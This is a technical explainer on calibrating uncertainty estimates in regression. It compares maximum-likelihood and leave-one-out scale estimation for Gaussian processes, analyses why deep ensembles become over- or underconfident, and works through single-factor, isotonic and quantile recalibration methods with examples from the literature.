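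Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each point from all the others and chooses the scale that makes the average squared standardised error 1. Here both predictions have an error of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36 before scaling, so the scale is 0.111. When the GP predicts one output from the other, maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 0.45, while leave-one-out gives 0.20, equal to the actual error.

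Leave-one-out can also give the larger scale. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the second prediction is much worse than the first, and the scales are 5 for maximum likelihood and 9 for leave-one-out. Maximum likelihood tends to give wider error bars than leave-one-out when predictions improve faster than the kernel implies, and narrower ones when they improve more slowly. Naslidnyk and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood scale is the average of the leave-$p$-out scales over all $p$. In the first example, these scales are 0.111 for $p=1$ and 1 for $p=2$, and their average is 0.556.

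### When the function is smoother than the kernel implies

Naslidnyk and colleagues worked out how far each method can correct for a kernel with the wrong smoothness. They studied noise-free data with a single input and a Brownian motion kernel, $k(x,x')=\min(x,x')$, and estimated only the output scale. Brownian motion is a continuous random path so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. With this kernel, the GP's mean joins neighbouring observations with straight lines.

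They describe the true function's smoothness with a number. Brownian motion has smoothness 1/2, and lower values mean rougher functions. Above 1 the function has a continuous slope, and at 3/2 that slope is about as jagged as Brownian motion. They call error bars asymptotically calibrated if, as data accumulate, the ratio of the expected squared error to the expected stated variance neither grows without limit nor falls to zero. This is weaker than correct coverage, since the bars may remain too wide or too narrow by a constant factor.

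Maximum likelihood can meet this condition for smoothness up to 1, and leave-one-out for smoothness up to 3/2. Below 1/2, the function is rougher than the kernel implies, and the unscaled error bars would become overconfident, but both estimates of the scale grow with the number of points and compensate. Above each method's upper limit, the estimated scale doesn't fall fast enough, so the error bars become more and more underconfident. In one of the paper's examples, where the smoothness was exactly 3/2, the estimated scale was 0.067 by maximum likelihood and 0.019 by leave-one-out. Because the width of the bars is proportional to the square root of the scale, the maximum likelihood bars were 1.9 times as wide, and visibly too wide.

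If we order the points from left to right, each one-step-ahead prediction is an extrapolation that repeats the last observed value. For a smooth function, its error is roughly the slope times the spacing. Maximum likelihood sets the scale from these extrapolation errors. But users mostly ask for predictions between two observations, where the straight line is far more accurate, so the error bars there are much too wide.

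A simple example is the function $f(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, observed at $N$ equally spaced points. The values below are the predicted standard deviation halfway between two neighbouring points, divided by the actual error there.

| How the output scale is set | $N=100$ | $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 2,000 | 63,246 |
| Maximum likelihood | 231 | 2,309 |
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 126 |
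| Leave-one-out without the two end points | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Maximum likelihood removes most of the excess width, but the intervals are still too wide by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of points. Leave-one-out also fails here, because the last point has no neighbour on its right and the GP has to extrapolate to it. With 100 observations, the error at that point is 0.02, compared with 0.0001 at each interior point, and it contributes more than 99% of the leave-one-out sum.

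The last row of the table shows interior cross-validation, a remedy that Naslidnyk and colleagues propose. It omits the first and last points from the sum and extends the range of smoothness from 3/2 to 2. The factor of 2.8 remains because removing a point doubles the gap the GP has to interpolate across, so leave-one-out errors are larger than those a user would see with the full training set.

These results cover one input, no noise and a single unknown setting. In experiments with Matérn kernels, a widely used family with adjustable smoothness, leave-one-out also adapted to a wider range of functions than maximum likelihood did. The paper leaves open whether this advantage holds with noise or many inputs. The results are still useful because many engineering simulations are smooth and noise-free, and a GP with too rough a kernel will tend to be underconfident on them even after training.

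### A wrong kernel that no scale can fix

A kernel can be wrong about more than smoothness. Ginsbourger and Schärer fitted a GP to a function of one input that oscillates in the middle third and is almost flat in the last third. They used ten evenly spaced points and a Matérn kernel that has the same settings across the domain. The GP's standard deviations were similar across the domain, but the errors were mostly in the left half. Changing the output scale would widen or narrow all the error bars together, so it could only balance bars that are too narrow on the left against bars that are too wide on the right.

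Bachoc (2013), in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, compared maximum likelihood with leave-one-out cross validation when the correlation function is wrong. He generated functions with one correlation function, fitted GPs with another, and measured how far the stated variance was from the expected squared error at new inputs. Leave-one-out gave the better variances. He found the same on standard test functions where he also estimated the length scales.

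Bachoc (2014), in *Asymptotic analysis of covariance parameter estimation for Gaussian processes*, compares maximum likelihood with cross-validation when no setting of the kernel is correct. With enough data, maximum likelihood finds the settings with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which measures how badly the GP describes the joint distribution of all the outputs. Cross-validation on squared error finds the settings that predict new points most accurately. In his simulations, the two methods could lead to very different settings. Neither method directly optimizes the coverage of intervals at new inputs.

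### Overfitting and underfitting

A GP can still overfit when trained on the marginal likelihood, because the complexity penalty covers only what enters the determinant. Lotfi and colleagues replaced the GP's constant prior mean with a small neural network and trained the network's weights on the marginal likelihood. The prior mean affects the data-fit term but not the determinant, so the network's complexity was not penalized. The network overfitted the training data, and the GP made poor predictions with narrow error bars outside the training region.

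A more flexible kernel carries a similar risk, even though it does enter the determinant. Kumar and Borovitskiy (2026) note in *Practical Non-Stationary Graph Gaussian Processes* that learning one more kernel parameter cannot lower their training marginal likelihood but can worsen the held-out NLL.

Underfitting has a different cause. Suppose a model's parameters have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, but the best parameters are far from zero. A prior wide enough to include them also includes many parameters that fit the data badly, and the marginal likelihood averages over all of them. It may therefore be higher for a narrow prior that excludes the best solution. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to what the marginal likelihood measures, which is how probable the training data were before the model had learned anything, whereas a user wants to know how well the model predicts after training.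 This bias towards underfitting disappears with more data.

Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic, each with Gaussian priors on its coefficients (which makes each model a simple GP). When the prior standard deviation of the slope was 1, the line, which was the correct model, had the highest marginal likelihood. When it was 100, the constant had the highest, with a log marginal likelihood of −158.8 compared with −160.8 for the line. The wide prior made the first few predictions very poor, although it hardly affects predictions once there are plenty of data.

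Their remedy is to train on part of the data, such as 10%, before scoring begins. On a scale comparable with the full marginal likelihood, the line then scored −150.9 and the constant −153.8. Lotfi and colleagues recommend a similar conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms. They call it a partial remedy because the remaining terms can still be overfitted. For a GP's output scale, dropping early terms would make the maximum likelihood estimate depend more on the late predictions, which are more like those a user makes.

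### Zero variance from two observations

The last column of the first table shows a more extreme failure. When both outputs equal 1, the NLL keeps falling as the correlation rises towards 1, because the data-fit term approaches 0.5 while the complexity term falls without limit. The length scale that minimises the NLL is infinite, and the GP then predicts 1 everywhere with zero variance.

Karvonen and Oates proved that, for many common kernels, this happens whenever there are two or more noise-free observations that all differ from the prior mean by the same constant. Such data can arise in practice when two computer models of the same process differ by a constant offset, or when a search for an optimum has sampled only a flat region. If the observations are not exactly constant, the length scale is finite, but the predictions can be very sensitive to small changes in the data.

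Estimating the output scale or the prior mean at the same time doesn't solve the problem, and one form of cross-validation fails in the same way. Adding a noise variance makes the problem well-posed, but the GP then no longer passes exactly through the data. In the paper's numerical tests, the length scale was again infinite when the assumed noise was large enough. Another option is to put a prior on the length scale, though the estimate then depends on that prior. This failure produces extreme overconfidence, while the smoothness problem produces underconfidence.

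### The case for maximum likelihood

If the kernel is correct, maximum likelihood is the better estimator. Bachoc shows that both estimates of the output scale are then right on average but vary by different amounts from one dataset to another. When the true scale is 1, the maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of $2/n$, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimator. With 100 points, its standard deviation is 0.14, so the error bars would typically be wrong by about 7%.

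The leave-one-out estimate has a variance of at least $2/n$, because its errors are correlated and so contain less information than $n$ independent errors would. In the two-point case with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1.64, compared with 1 for maximum likelihood. Bachoc constructs a case where the variance comes arbitrarily close to 2 for any number of points. In that case, the outputs almost always sum to nearly zero, so the GP predicts each one as minus the sum of the others. All $n$ leave-one-out errors are then nearly identical, so averaging them barely reduces the variance.

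Ginsbourger and Schärer proved that correcting the leave-one-out errors for these correlations gives exactly the maximum likelihood estimate of the scale. The correction uses the correlations implied by the kernel, so it helps only to the extent that the kernel is accurate. Leave-one-out without the correction is less efficient because it ignores the correlations, but for the same reason it can do better when the kernel's correlations are wrong.

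Leave-one-out errors also depend on where the data lie. Ginsbourger and Schärer placed 20 points in ten pairs on an interval of length 1, with the points in each pair at most 0.002 apart. Because each held-out point had such a close neighbour, the leave-one-out errors were tiny and did not reflect the much larger errors between the pairs. Holding out both points of a pair together made the errors informative again. A scale based on the tiny errors would describe predictions within 0.002 of a data point, which few users need.

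There are also practical reasons to start with maximum likelihood. It doesn't require choosing how to split the data, and its gradient can be used to tune many hyperparameters at once. Lotfi and colleagues criticize it elsewhere, but they write that it works much better than standard cross-validation for learning GP kernels.

Computing the leave-one-out scale as well costs very little. No refitting is necessary, because the error and variance for point $i$ follow from the matrix inverse that the GP already uses:

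$$y_i - m_{\setminus i}(x_i) = \frac{(K^{-1}\mathbf{y})_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}, \qquad v_{\setminus i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}$$

The subscript $\setminus i$ means a prediction from all the points except $i$. If the kernel is correct, the two scales should differ only by chance, so a large gap between them on a large, well-spread dataset is a sign that the kernel is wrong.

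## Why are raw ensembles miscalibrated, and in which direction?

Maximum likelihood sets a Gaussian process's output scale from its errors in predicting each training point from the ones before it. Deep ensembles have no such step, because each member minimises its own negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the ensemble variance is computed only after training. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing in this procedure makes the ensemble variance match the size of the errors.

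They also describe two opposing effects. Variance heads overfit the training data, which makes the error bars too narrow, while averaging the members reduces the error but not the predicted variance, which makes the error bars too wide. Either effect can be larger. On molecules like those in the training set, Busk and colleagues had to shrink their ensembles' variances to about 0.3 times the raw values on average, but on molecules from a different dataset they had to enlarge them.

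### What makes the error bars too narrow

A variance head is trained on the residuals at the training points, which are smaller than the errors on new points because the network has already fitted its mean to the training outputs. For linear regression, we can calculate this gap exactly. If we fit a linear model with $p$ coefficients by least squares to $n$ outputs with noise variance $t^2$, the squared residual on the training points averages $t^2(1-p/n)$, while the squared error for new outcomes at the same inputs averages $t^2(1+p/n)$. With 100 points and 20 coefficients, these are $0.8t^2$ and $1.2t^2$. A variance fitted to the residuals is then a third too small, and the error bars should be 1.22 times as wide.

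An ensemble of these linear models would not help. Least squares has a single solution here, so five models trained from different random starts would reach the same coefficients, and their predictions would have zero spread. All five would also have the same error, because noise in the training outputs they share has pulled the coefficients away from their true values.

Neural networks have many solutions, so the members of an ensemble differ, but they also share some errors, and the spread of their predictions doesn't measure those. The members may all miss a pattern that their architecture represents poorly, fit the same noise, or extrapolate in the same wrong direction in a region without data.

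Squared-error training is a third cause of miscalibration, because the spread of the members' predictions leaves out the noise in new observations. When data are noisy and plentiful, this omission can matter more than all the other causes.

### What makes the error bars too wide

If there is no noise and no shared error, the members scatter independently around the true value, and their spread shows roughly how far a single member lies from the truth. But the ensemble predicts the average of the members, whose errors partly cancel. With 16 members, the squared error of the average is typically one sixteenth of a single member's, while the spread stays about the same size.

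The standard ensemble formula does not divide the spread by roughly the number of members, as a statistician would when estimating the standard error of a mean. Dividing would fix this case, but it would make the error bars far too narrow wherever the members share an error.

An accurate variance head increases the ensemble's excess variance. If a member's predicted variance matches its squared error on new points, it already includes the error that differs between members. The ensemble formula then adds the spread of the members' predictions, which counts that error a second time, even though averaging has removed most of it.

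### One formula for both directions

Four quantities at a given input are enough to combine these effects:

- $t^2$ is the variance of the noise in a new observation.
- $b$ is the error that all members share.
- $V$ is the variance of the members' individual errors, which we take to be independent.
- $a$ is the average variance that the members state.

Averaging $M$ members leaves the noise and the shared error unchanged and divides $V$ by $M$, so the expected squared error is $t^2+b^2+V/M$. The expected spread is $V(M-1)/M$. It is slightly less than $V$ because the formula measures the members' deviations from their own average, which lies closer to them than the truth does. The scale factor $s$ that makes the combined variance match the squared error is therefore given by

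$$s^2 = \frac{t^2+b^2+V/M}{a+V(M-1)/M}$$

A value above 1 means that the raw ensemble is overconfident, and a value below 1 means that it is underconfident. Here is $s$ in six situations:

| Situation | $M=2$ | $M=4$ | $M=5$ | $M=8$ | $M=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, no shared error, no stated variance | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Same, but each member states its own error variance ($a=V$) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
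| Large shared error ($b=2\sqrt{V}$), no noise, no stated variance | 3.00 | 2.38 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Noisy data ($t^2=10V$), correct variance heads ($a=10V$) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Noisy data, overfitted variance heads ($a=5V$) | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Noisy data, squared-error training ($a=0$) | 4.58 | 3.70 | 3.57 | 3.40 | 3.28 |

In the first row, the formula reduces to $s^2=1/(M-1)$, so a two-member ensemble happens to be calibrated, while a sixteen-member ensemble has error bars almost four times too wide. With a shared error twice the size of the typical individual error, a five-member ensemble has error bars that are too narrow by a factor of 2.29. When noise dominates, calibration depends almost entirely on the variance heads rather than on the spread between members.

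The factor falls from left to right in every row because extra members reduce the error and increase the expected spread. Adding members therefore worsens the calibration of an underconfident ensemble and slightly improves that of an overconfident one. It can't remove overconfidence caused by shared error or missing noise, since $s^2$ never falls below $(t^2+b^2)/(a+V)$.

An ensemble can also be calibrated by coincidence. If the variance heads predict the noise variance exactly, a five-member ensemble is calibrated when the shared error is $0.77\sqrt{V}$, but nothing in training pushes the shared error towards that value.

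The formula compares the average squared error with the average variance. Minimising the NLL instead sets $s^2$ to the average of the pointwise ratios of squared error to variance. This matters for small ensembles because a few members sometimes agree by chance, which gives a tiny spread and an enormous ratio. In the first row's setting, with Gaussian errors, the fitted $s^2$ would be $1/(M-3)$. Four members would then need a factor $s$ of 1 instead of 0.58, while sixteen would need 0.28, close to the value in the table. With two or three members, the average ratio is infinite. Variance heads limit the problem by keeping the total variance away from zero.

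### Yang and Yee's identity

Yang and Yee explain the underconfidence of their missile ensembles with an exact identity. They define a gap, the squared error minus the stated variance, which is positive on average for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. The identity relates the ensemble's gap to those of its members:

$$(y-\mu_*)^2-\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[(y-\mu_m)^2-\sigma_m^2\right] - 2\times\text{spread}$$

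The factor of 2 arises because the squared error of the average prediction is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the spread, and the combined variance is higher than the members' average stated variance by the same amount. This identity holds for any ensemble and any outcome, even if the errors are not independent or Gaussian.

In the first example of a five-member ensemble earlier, the average stated variance was 0.04 and the spread 0.02, so the combined variance was 0.06. Suppose that many points have these values. The effect of ensembling on calibration then depends on how large the members' errors are:

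| Members' average squared error | Members' gap | Ensemble's squared error | Ensemble's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Calibrated members produce an underconfident ensemble (second row). Members that are overconfident by twice the spread produce a calibrated ensemble (fourth row), and members that are more overconfident than that produce an ensemble that is still overconfident, but less so than its members. Ensembling brings the gap closer to zero whenever the members' gap is larger than the spread.

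The identity gives the direction of the change but not the ensemble's final calibration. To conclude that an ensemble is underconfident, we also need to know that its members were calibrated, or at least not too overconfident. Yang and Yee's warning that extra diversity among members worsens the uncertainty estimates depends on the same condition, because more disagreement would usually help an overconfident ensemble.

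The identity also doesn't fully explain the effect of ensemble size. The expected spread less than doubles, from $V/2$ with two members to $15V/16$ with sixteen, but Yang and Yee's average fitted factor fell more than fivefold over that range, from 0.77 to 0.14. Under the factor formula, the drop could be at most 3.9-fold, and only if averaging also cut the RMSE by a factor of 2.8, but in their results RMSE barely changed with the number of members.

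The members of a two-member ensemble can agree by chance, which raises the fitted factor for small ensembles and could explain part of the difference. Alternatively, a few hard points with large shared errors may have dominated the RMSE while the errors at many easy points kept shrinking. A factor fitted by NLL weights each point by its error relative to its error bar, so the shrinking errors would change the factor even though they didn't change the RMSE. The published averages aren't detailed enough to distinguish these explanations.

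### The argument began in classification

Yang and Yee adapted their identity from Rahaman and Thiéry's work on classifiers, *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020; NeurIPS 2021). The original gap used the Brier score (a squared error for class probabilities) and a term for how spread out the probabilities are. Rahaman and Thiéry found that ensembling improves accuracy but not necessarily calibration. Calibration could even get worse when they trained the members with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels.

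Averaging the predictions of calibrated classifiers can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes. Each one gives its preferred class a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If we average their probabilities, the ensemble picks the class that at least two of them prefer, and it is right 78% of the time. But the probability it gives that class is only 62% on average, because the probability falls whenever one classifier disagrees.

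Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, call a model top-label calibrated if its average confidence in the class it chooses equals its accuracy. They prove that if an ensemble and all its members are calibrated in this sense, the ensemble can be no more accurate than its members are on average, because its confidence in its chosen class can't exceed the average of the members' confidences in their own choices. An ensemble of calibrated members that is more accurate than its members are on average must therefore be underconfident.

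The result depends on the definition of calibration. Wu and Gales also show that calibrated members always give a calibrated ensemble if one checks the probabilities of all classes together over the whole dataset. That check can miss the underconfidence in the three-classifier example because the ensemble gives too little probability to the chosen class and too much to the other, and the two errors cancel.

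As with the top-label result, calibrating the members of a regression ensemble separately isn't enough. The second row of the factor table shows that the error bars can still be three times too wide after five calibrated members are combined. Rahaman and Thiéry recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then calibrating the average.

### How the training loss changes the direction

Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, compared the two common training losses directly. Their models predict forest biomass density in part of the Colombian Amazon from satellite data, with measurements from an orbiting laser instrument as the target. They trained one ensemble of five networks on squared error, using the spread of their predictions as the error bar, and another on the NLL with variance heads. They repeated the comparison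 with ten random seeds and kept a buffer between training and test areas.

| | Squared error | NLL | Calibrated Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of standardised errors | 10.26 | 1.76 | 1 |
| Coverage within 1 standard deviation | 41.8% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Coverage within 2 | 69.8% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Coverage within 3 | 82.3% | 96.5% | 99.7% |

The NLL removed most of the overconfidence, as expected for noisy data, and accuracy also improved slightly. Young and Keshav conclude that the NLL is necessary but not sufficient, and describe the NLL ensemble as still overconfident. Its wide intervals do contain too few outcomes, but its one-standard-deviation interval contains slightly too many. If the errors were Gaussian and the error bars were uniformly too narrow by a factor of 1.76, that interval would contain only 43% of outcomes. A minority of very large standardised errors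 must therefore account for the figure of 1.76.

Young and Keshav attribute the remaining overconfidence to information missing from the networks' inputs. Each member predicts from the features of one location, so it can't widen its error bar when nearby measurements scatter. In the formula, this would be an error that all members share, in their variances as well as their means.

Some ensembles fit the combined variance during training. The shallow ensembles of Schäfer and colleagues share every layer except the last, and all members train together on a negative log-likelihood that uses the ensemble's mean and spread. A spread that is too small for the errors raises the loss, so training can widen the spread. On five datasets of atomic energies and forces, the scale factors fitted afterwards were between 0.6 and 1.2, and most were within 0.1 of 1.

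For comparison, Schäfer and colleagues trained single models on squared error and estimated uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss around the final weights. Those models needed factors from 0.4 to 2.6. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the error bars came from a Laplace approximation rather than an ensemble.

The shallow ensembles allow a cleaner comparison. With an NLL loss for the energies and squared error for the forces, the energy uncertainties were informative on all five datasets. But with the scale factor fitted to the energies, the force uncertainties were worse than a constant error bar on three of the five, and on two of those the relative log-likelihood was around −600%. Adding an NLL loss for the forces made the relative log-likelihood positive on every dataset. The loss calibrated the quantities it included,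 but good error bars for the energies did not guarantee good ones for the forces, even though forces are derivatives of the energy.

### Tuning the members for the ensemble

Practitioners can also train the members separately but choose the training settings by the ensemble's performance. Most tune a single network and reuse its settings for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested tuning for ensemble performance on four classification tasks (images, graphs, tables and text), using ensembles of four or eight members.

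Their clearest result concerns early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Members trained longer when they all stopped based on the ensemble's NLL than when each stopped based on its own. The longer training generally worsened the individual members' calibration and NLL, but it lowered the ensembles' error and NLL. The ensembles' calibration improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. This fits the identity, because moderate overconfidence in the members offsets the underconfidence that averaging adds.

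Tuning weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had smaller and less consistent effects. The best penalty for the ensemble was weaker than for a single network on three tasks and the same on the fourth. The weaker penalty reduced the expected calibration error from 0.009 to 0.006 on the image task but raised it from 0.001 to 0.004 on the tabular task, even though accuracy improved. Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose the penalty by NLL, so a gain in accuracy could outweigh a loss in calibration.

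They also recalibrated each member of the image ensemble separately with temperature scaling, the classification counterpart of a scale factor. This improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. None of these experiments involves regression, where the effects could differ in size.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite earlier work on a risk of joint training called "learner collusion", in which ensemble members increase their disagreement in ways that don't improve predictions on new data. A loss that favors a suitable spread on the training set can't rule this out, so a jointly trained ensemble should still be checked on held-out points.

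### Ensembles without neural networks

The same miscalibration appears when the ensemble members are Gaussian processes (GPs). In *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021) trained each member on a random resample of the data (bootstrapping) and used the spread of the predictions as the error bar. On computed activation energies for 408 metal-impurity pairs, an ensemble of 200 GPs had standardised errors with a standard deviation of 2.18, so its error bars were less than half as wide as they should have been. After recalibration, the standard deviation was 0.96. A single GP using its own error bars scored 0.88 on the same data, which is slightly underconfident.

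The members' kernels and training algorithm can't be the whole cause, since the single GP used the same ones. The two methods differed in the source of the error bar. Palmer and colleagues split the expected squared error into bias, variance and noise, where bias is the error that would remain after averaging over all possible training sets. The bootstrap spread estimates only the variance, and imperfectly, because resamples of one dataset are not new datasets. The spread of a deep ensemble without resampling captures even less, since its members are all trained on the same data and differ only in their random starts and shuffling.

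An ensemble of 500 linear models on the same energies was also overconfident, at 1.57. A straight-line model has a large bias when the true relationship is curved, and all 500 members share that bias.

Random forests, which are bootstrap ensembles of decision trees, instead had error bars that were too wide on one synthetic and two materials datasets, where their standardised errors had standard deviations of 0.68 to 0.77. Deep trees have little bias and differ a lot from each other, and averaging 500 of them removes most of their individual errors. This is close to the first row of the factor table, although the trees' errors are far from independent.

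Palmer and colleagues then added noise to the synthetic data, which tests the role of $t^2$ while keeping the method fixed. They expressed the noise level in units of the original outputs' standard deviation.

| Added noise | Standard deviation of the forest's standardised errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 |

The forest changed from underconfident to slightly overconfident. The change is much smaller than it would be for smooth models, probably because deep trees fit the noise in their own resamples. The trees therefore disagree more as the noise increases, so their spread captures some of the uncertainty it would otherwise miss.

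Young and Keshav varied the maximum depth of forests of 1,000 trees on the biomass data. The standard deviation of the standardised errors was 1.65 at depth 20, 4.4 at depth 8, 11.6 at depth 4 and 62 at depth 1, where each tree makes a single split. Shallow trees tend to make the same few splits, so their predictions are similar and share large errors. Between depth 8 and depth 20, $R^2$ rose only from 0.709 to 0.715, but the error bars went from more than four times too narrow to less than twice too narrow.

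## What does recalibration change, and what can it not repair?

If a model's error bars are four times too narrow everywhere, multiplying them all by four corrects them. Recalibration estimates such a correction from a calibration set, which is a set of points not used in training, and does not change the trained model. More flexible recalibration methods can correct more kinds of fault, but they need more calibration points and can more easily fit chance errors.

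### One scale factor

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Predict every calibration point and compute its standardised error, $z_i=(y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$.
2. Set the scale factor $s$ to the root mean square of these errors.
3. Multiply the standard deviation of every later prediction by $s$.

Step 2 follows from minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If we replace every $\sigma_i$ by $s\sigma_i$, the average NLL over $n$ calibration points is

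$$\text{NLL}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2 + \frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 + C$$

where $C$ does not depend on $s$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2$$

*Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) gives the same closed form as an alternative to a numerical search.

Suppose five calibration points have standardised errors of 0.5, −1.5, 2, −0.5 and 3. Their squares sum to 15.75, so $s^2=15.75/5=3.15$ and $s=1.77$. The raw 95% intervals contain three of the five outcomes, and the rescaled ones contain all five. The largest error contributes 9 of the 15.75, and without that point $s$ would be 1.30. If the errors are Gaussian, the typical relative error of $s$ with $n$ calibration points is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 7% for 100 points and 2% for 1,000.

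### How much of an NLL gap is only scale

*Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) splits the NLL into a calibration term, half the average squared standardised error, and a sharpness term, half the average log variance. Scaling by the best $s$ lowers the calibration term from $s^2/2$ to $1/2$ and raises the sharpness term by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2$. The net gain per point is

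$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^2-1-\ln s^2\right)$$

For the five points this is 0.50 nats. Other factors give very different gains:

| Scale factor $s$ | Gain in nats per point |
|---|---|
| 0.14 (Yang and Yee's average for sixteen members) | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 1.77 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 47.2 |

A reader can use this formula to work out how much of a published NLL gap comes from scale. Suppose an ensemble has a raw NLL of 1.9 and a scale factor of 1.77, while a Gaussian process (GP) has a raw NLL of 1.4 and a scale factor of 1. Rescaling removes the whole gap, so the GP ranked higher only because of the width of the ensemble's error bars.

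The gain holds exactly only on the calibration set. If the average squared standardised error on the test set is $t^2$, the gain there is $\tfrac{1}{2}[t^2(1-1/s^2)-\ln s^2]$. If we fit $s^2=3.15$ to the five points but $t^2$ is 1.69, the value without the largest error, the gain is only 0.002 nats. If the raw model was calibrated on the test data ($t^2=1$), scaling by the same factor raises its NLL by 0.23 nats.

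Small ensembles without variance heads need extra care, because members sometimes agree by chance and this inflates $s$. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) recommends a corrected formula for an ensemble of $M$ members:

$$s^2 = -\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-3}{M-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2$$

The correction requires at least four members. With five, it would reduce the 3.15 above to 1.375 and $s$ from 1.77 to 1.17. But the corrected factor is for an ensemble with an unlimited number of members. For the five members in use, the uncorrected factor still gives the lowest Gaussian NLL on the calibration set.

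### A factor that varies with the stated variance

If a model's narrow error bars are too narrow and its wide ones too wide, a single scaling factor can't correct both. Palmer and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with $a\sigma+b$ and choose $a$ and $b$ to minimize NLL. Another option is to group the calibration points by predicted uncertainty and compute a separate $s$ for each group.

Busk and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best non-decreasing function without requiring fixed bins:

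1. Sort the calibration points by stated variance and note the squared error of each.
2. Wherever a squared error is smaller than the one before it, replace both with their average, and keep pooling neighbours until the values never decrease.
3. For a new prediction, look up its stated variance and use the pooled value there as the new variance.

Here are the five points again, with stated variances of 1 to 5:

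| Stated variance | Squared error | Variance after one factor | Variance after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.30 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.45 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.60 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 15.75 | 45 |

Isotonic regression lowers the NLL on these points by a further 0.29 nats, but mostly by fitting individual errors, so it would probably do worse on new data. This problem shrinks with thousands of points, because each pooled value then averages many errors. Levi and colleagues prefer a single factor partly because it is less likely to overfit. They also note that isotonic regression imposes a minimum and a maximum standard deviation. An error bar far from the training data therefore can't be wider than the widest one the calibration set supports.

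Busk and colleagues got better results from isotonic regression than from multiplying every variance by a single factor. They calibrated on 10,000 molecules, which they also used to decide when to stop training. For one of their molecular energies, the factor that isotonic regression applied to the variance averaged 0.30 on the test set with a standard deviation of 0.53, so the correction differed greatly between molecules.

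Busk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied the method to five-member ensembles on two larger datasets. ENCE fell sharply for ensembles trained on the NLL:

| Dataset and output | ENCE before | ENCE after |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, energy | 0.265 | 0.060 |
| ANI-1x, forces | 0.296 | 0.009 |
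| Transition1x, energy | 0.334 | 0.091 |
| Transition1x, forces | 0.450 | 0.065 |

### Remapping the quantiles

The methods so far change the width of a Gaussian but not its shape. The quantile correction of Kuleshov and colleagues can also change the shape:

1. For each calibration point, compute the probability that the model gave to an outcome at or below the observed one.
2. For each probability $p$, find the share of calibration points whose computed value is at most $p$.
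3. Fit a non-decreasing function $R$ from $p$ to that share.
4. Replace each predicted cumulative probability $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

In the five-point example, the model puts 97.7% of its probability below an outcome two standard deviations above the mean. Four of the five outcomes, or 80%, lie at or below that level. The method therefore uses the model's 97.7% quantile as the new 80% quantile, which moves the 80% quantile from 0.84 to 2 standard deviations above the mean.

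For Gaussian predictions, each remapped quantile lies the same number of predicted standard deviations from the mean at every input. Remapping can therefore correct for heavy-tailed or skewed errors, but it uses the same distribution shape for all inputs. This is why random error bars could pass the coverage check after remapping.

Levi and colleagues compared remapping with scaling by a single factor on an object detector that predicts the position and size of bounding boxes in road scenes. They trained it on one image collection, recalibrated it on about 6,000 images from another and tested it on about 1,500 more. The fitted scale factors were only 1.1 to 1.2.

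| Box output | Raw ENCE | One factor | Quantile remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

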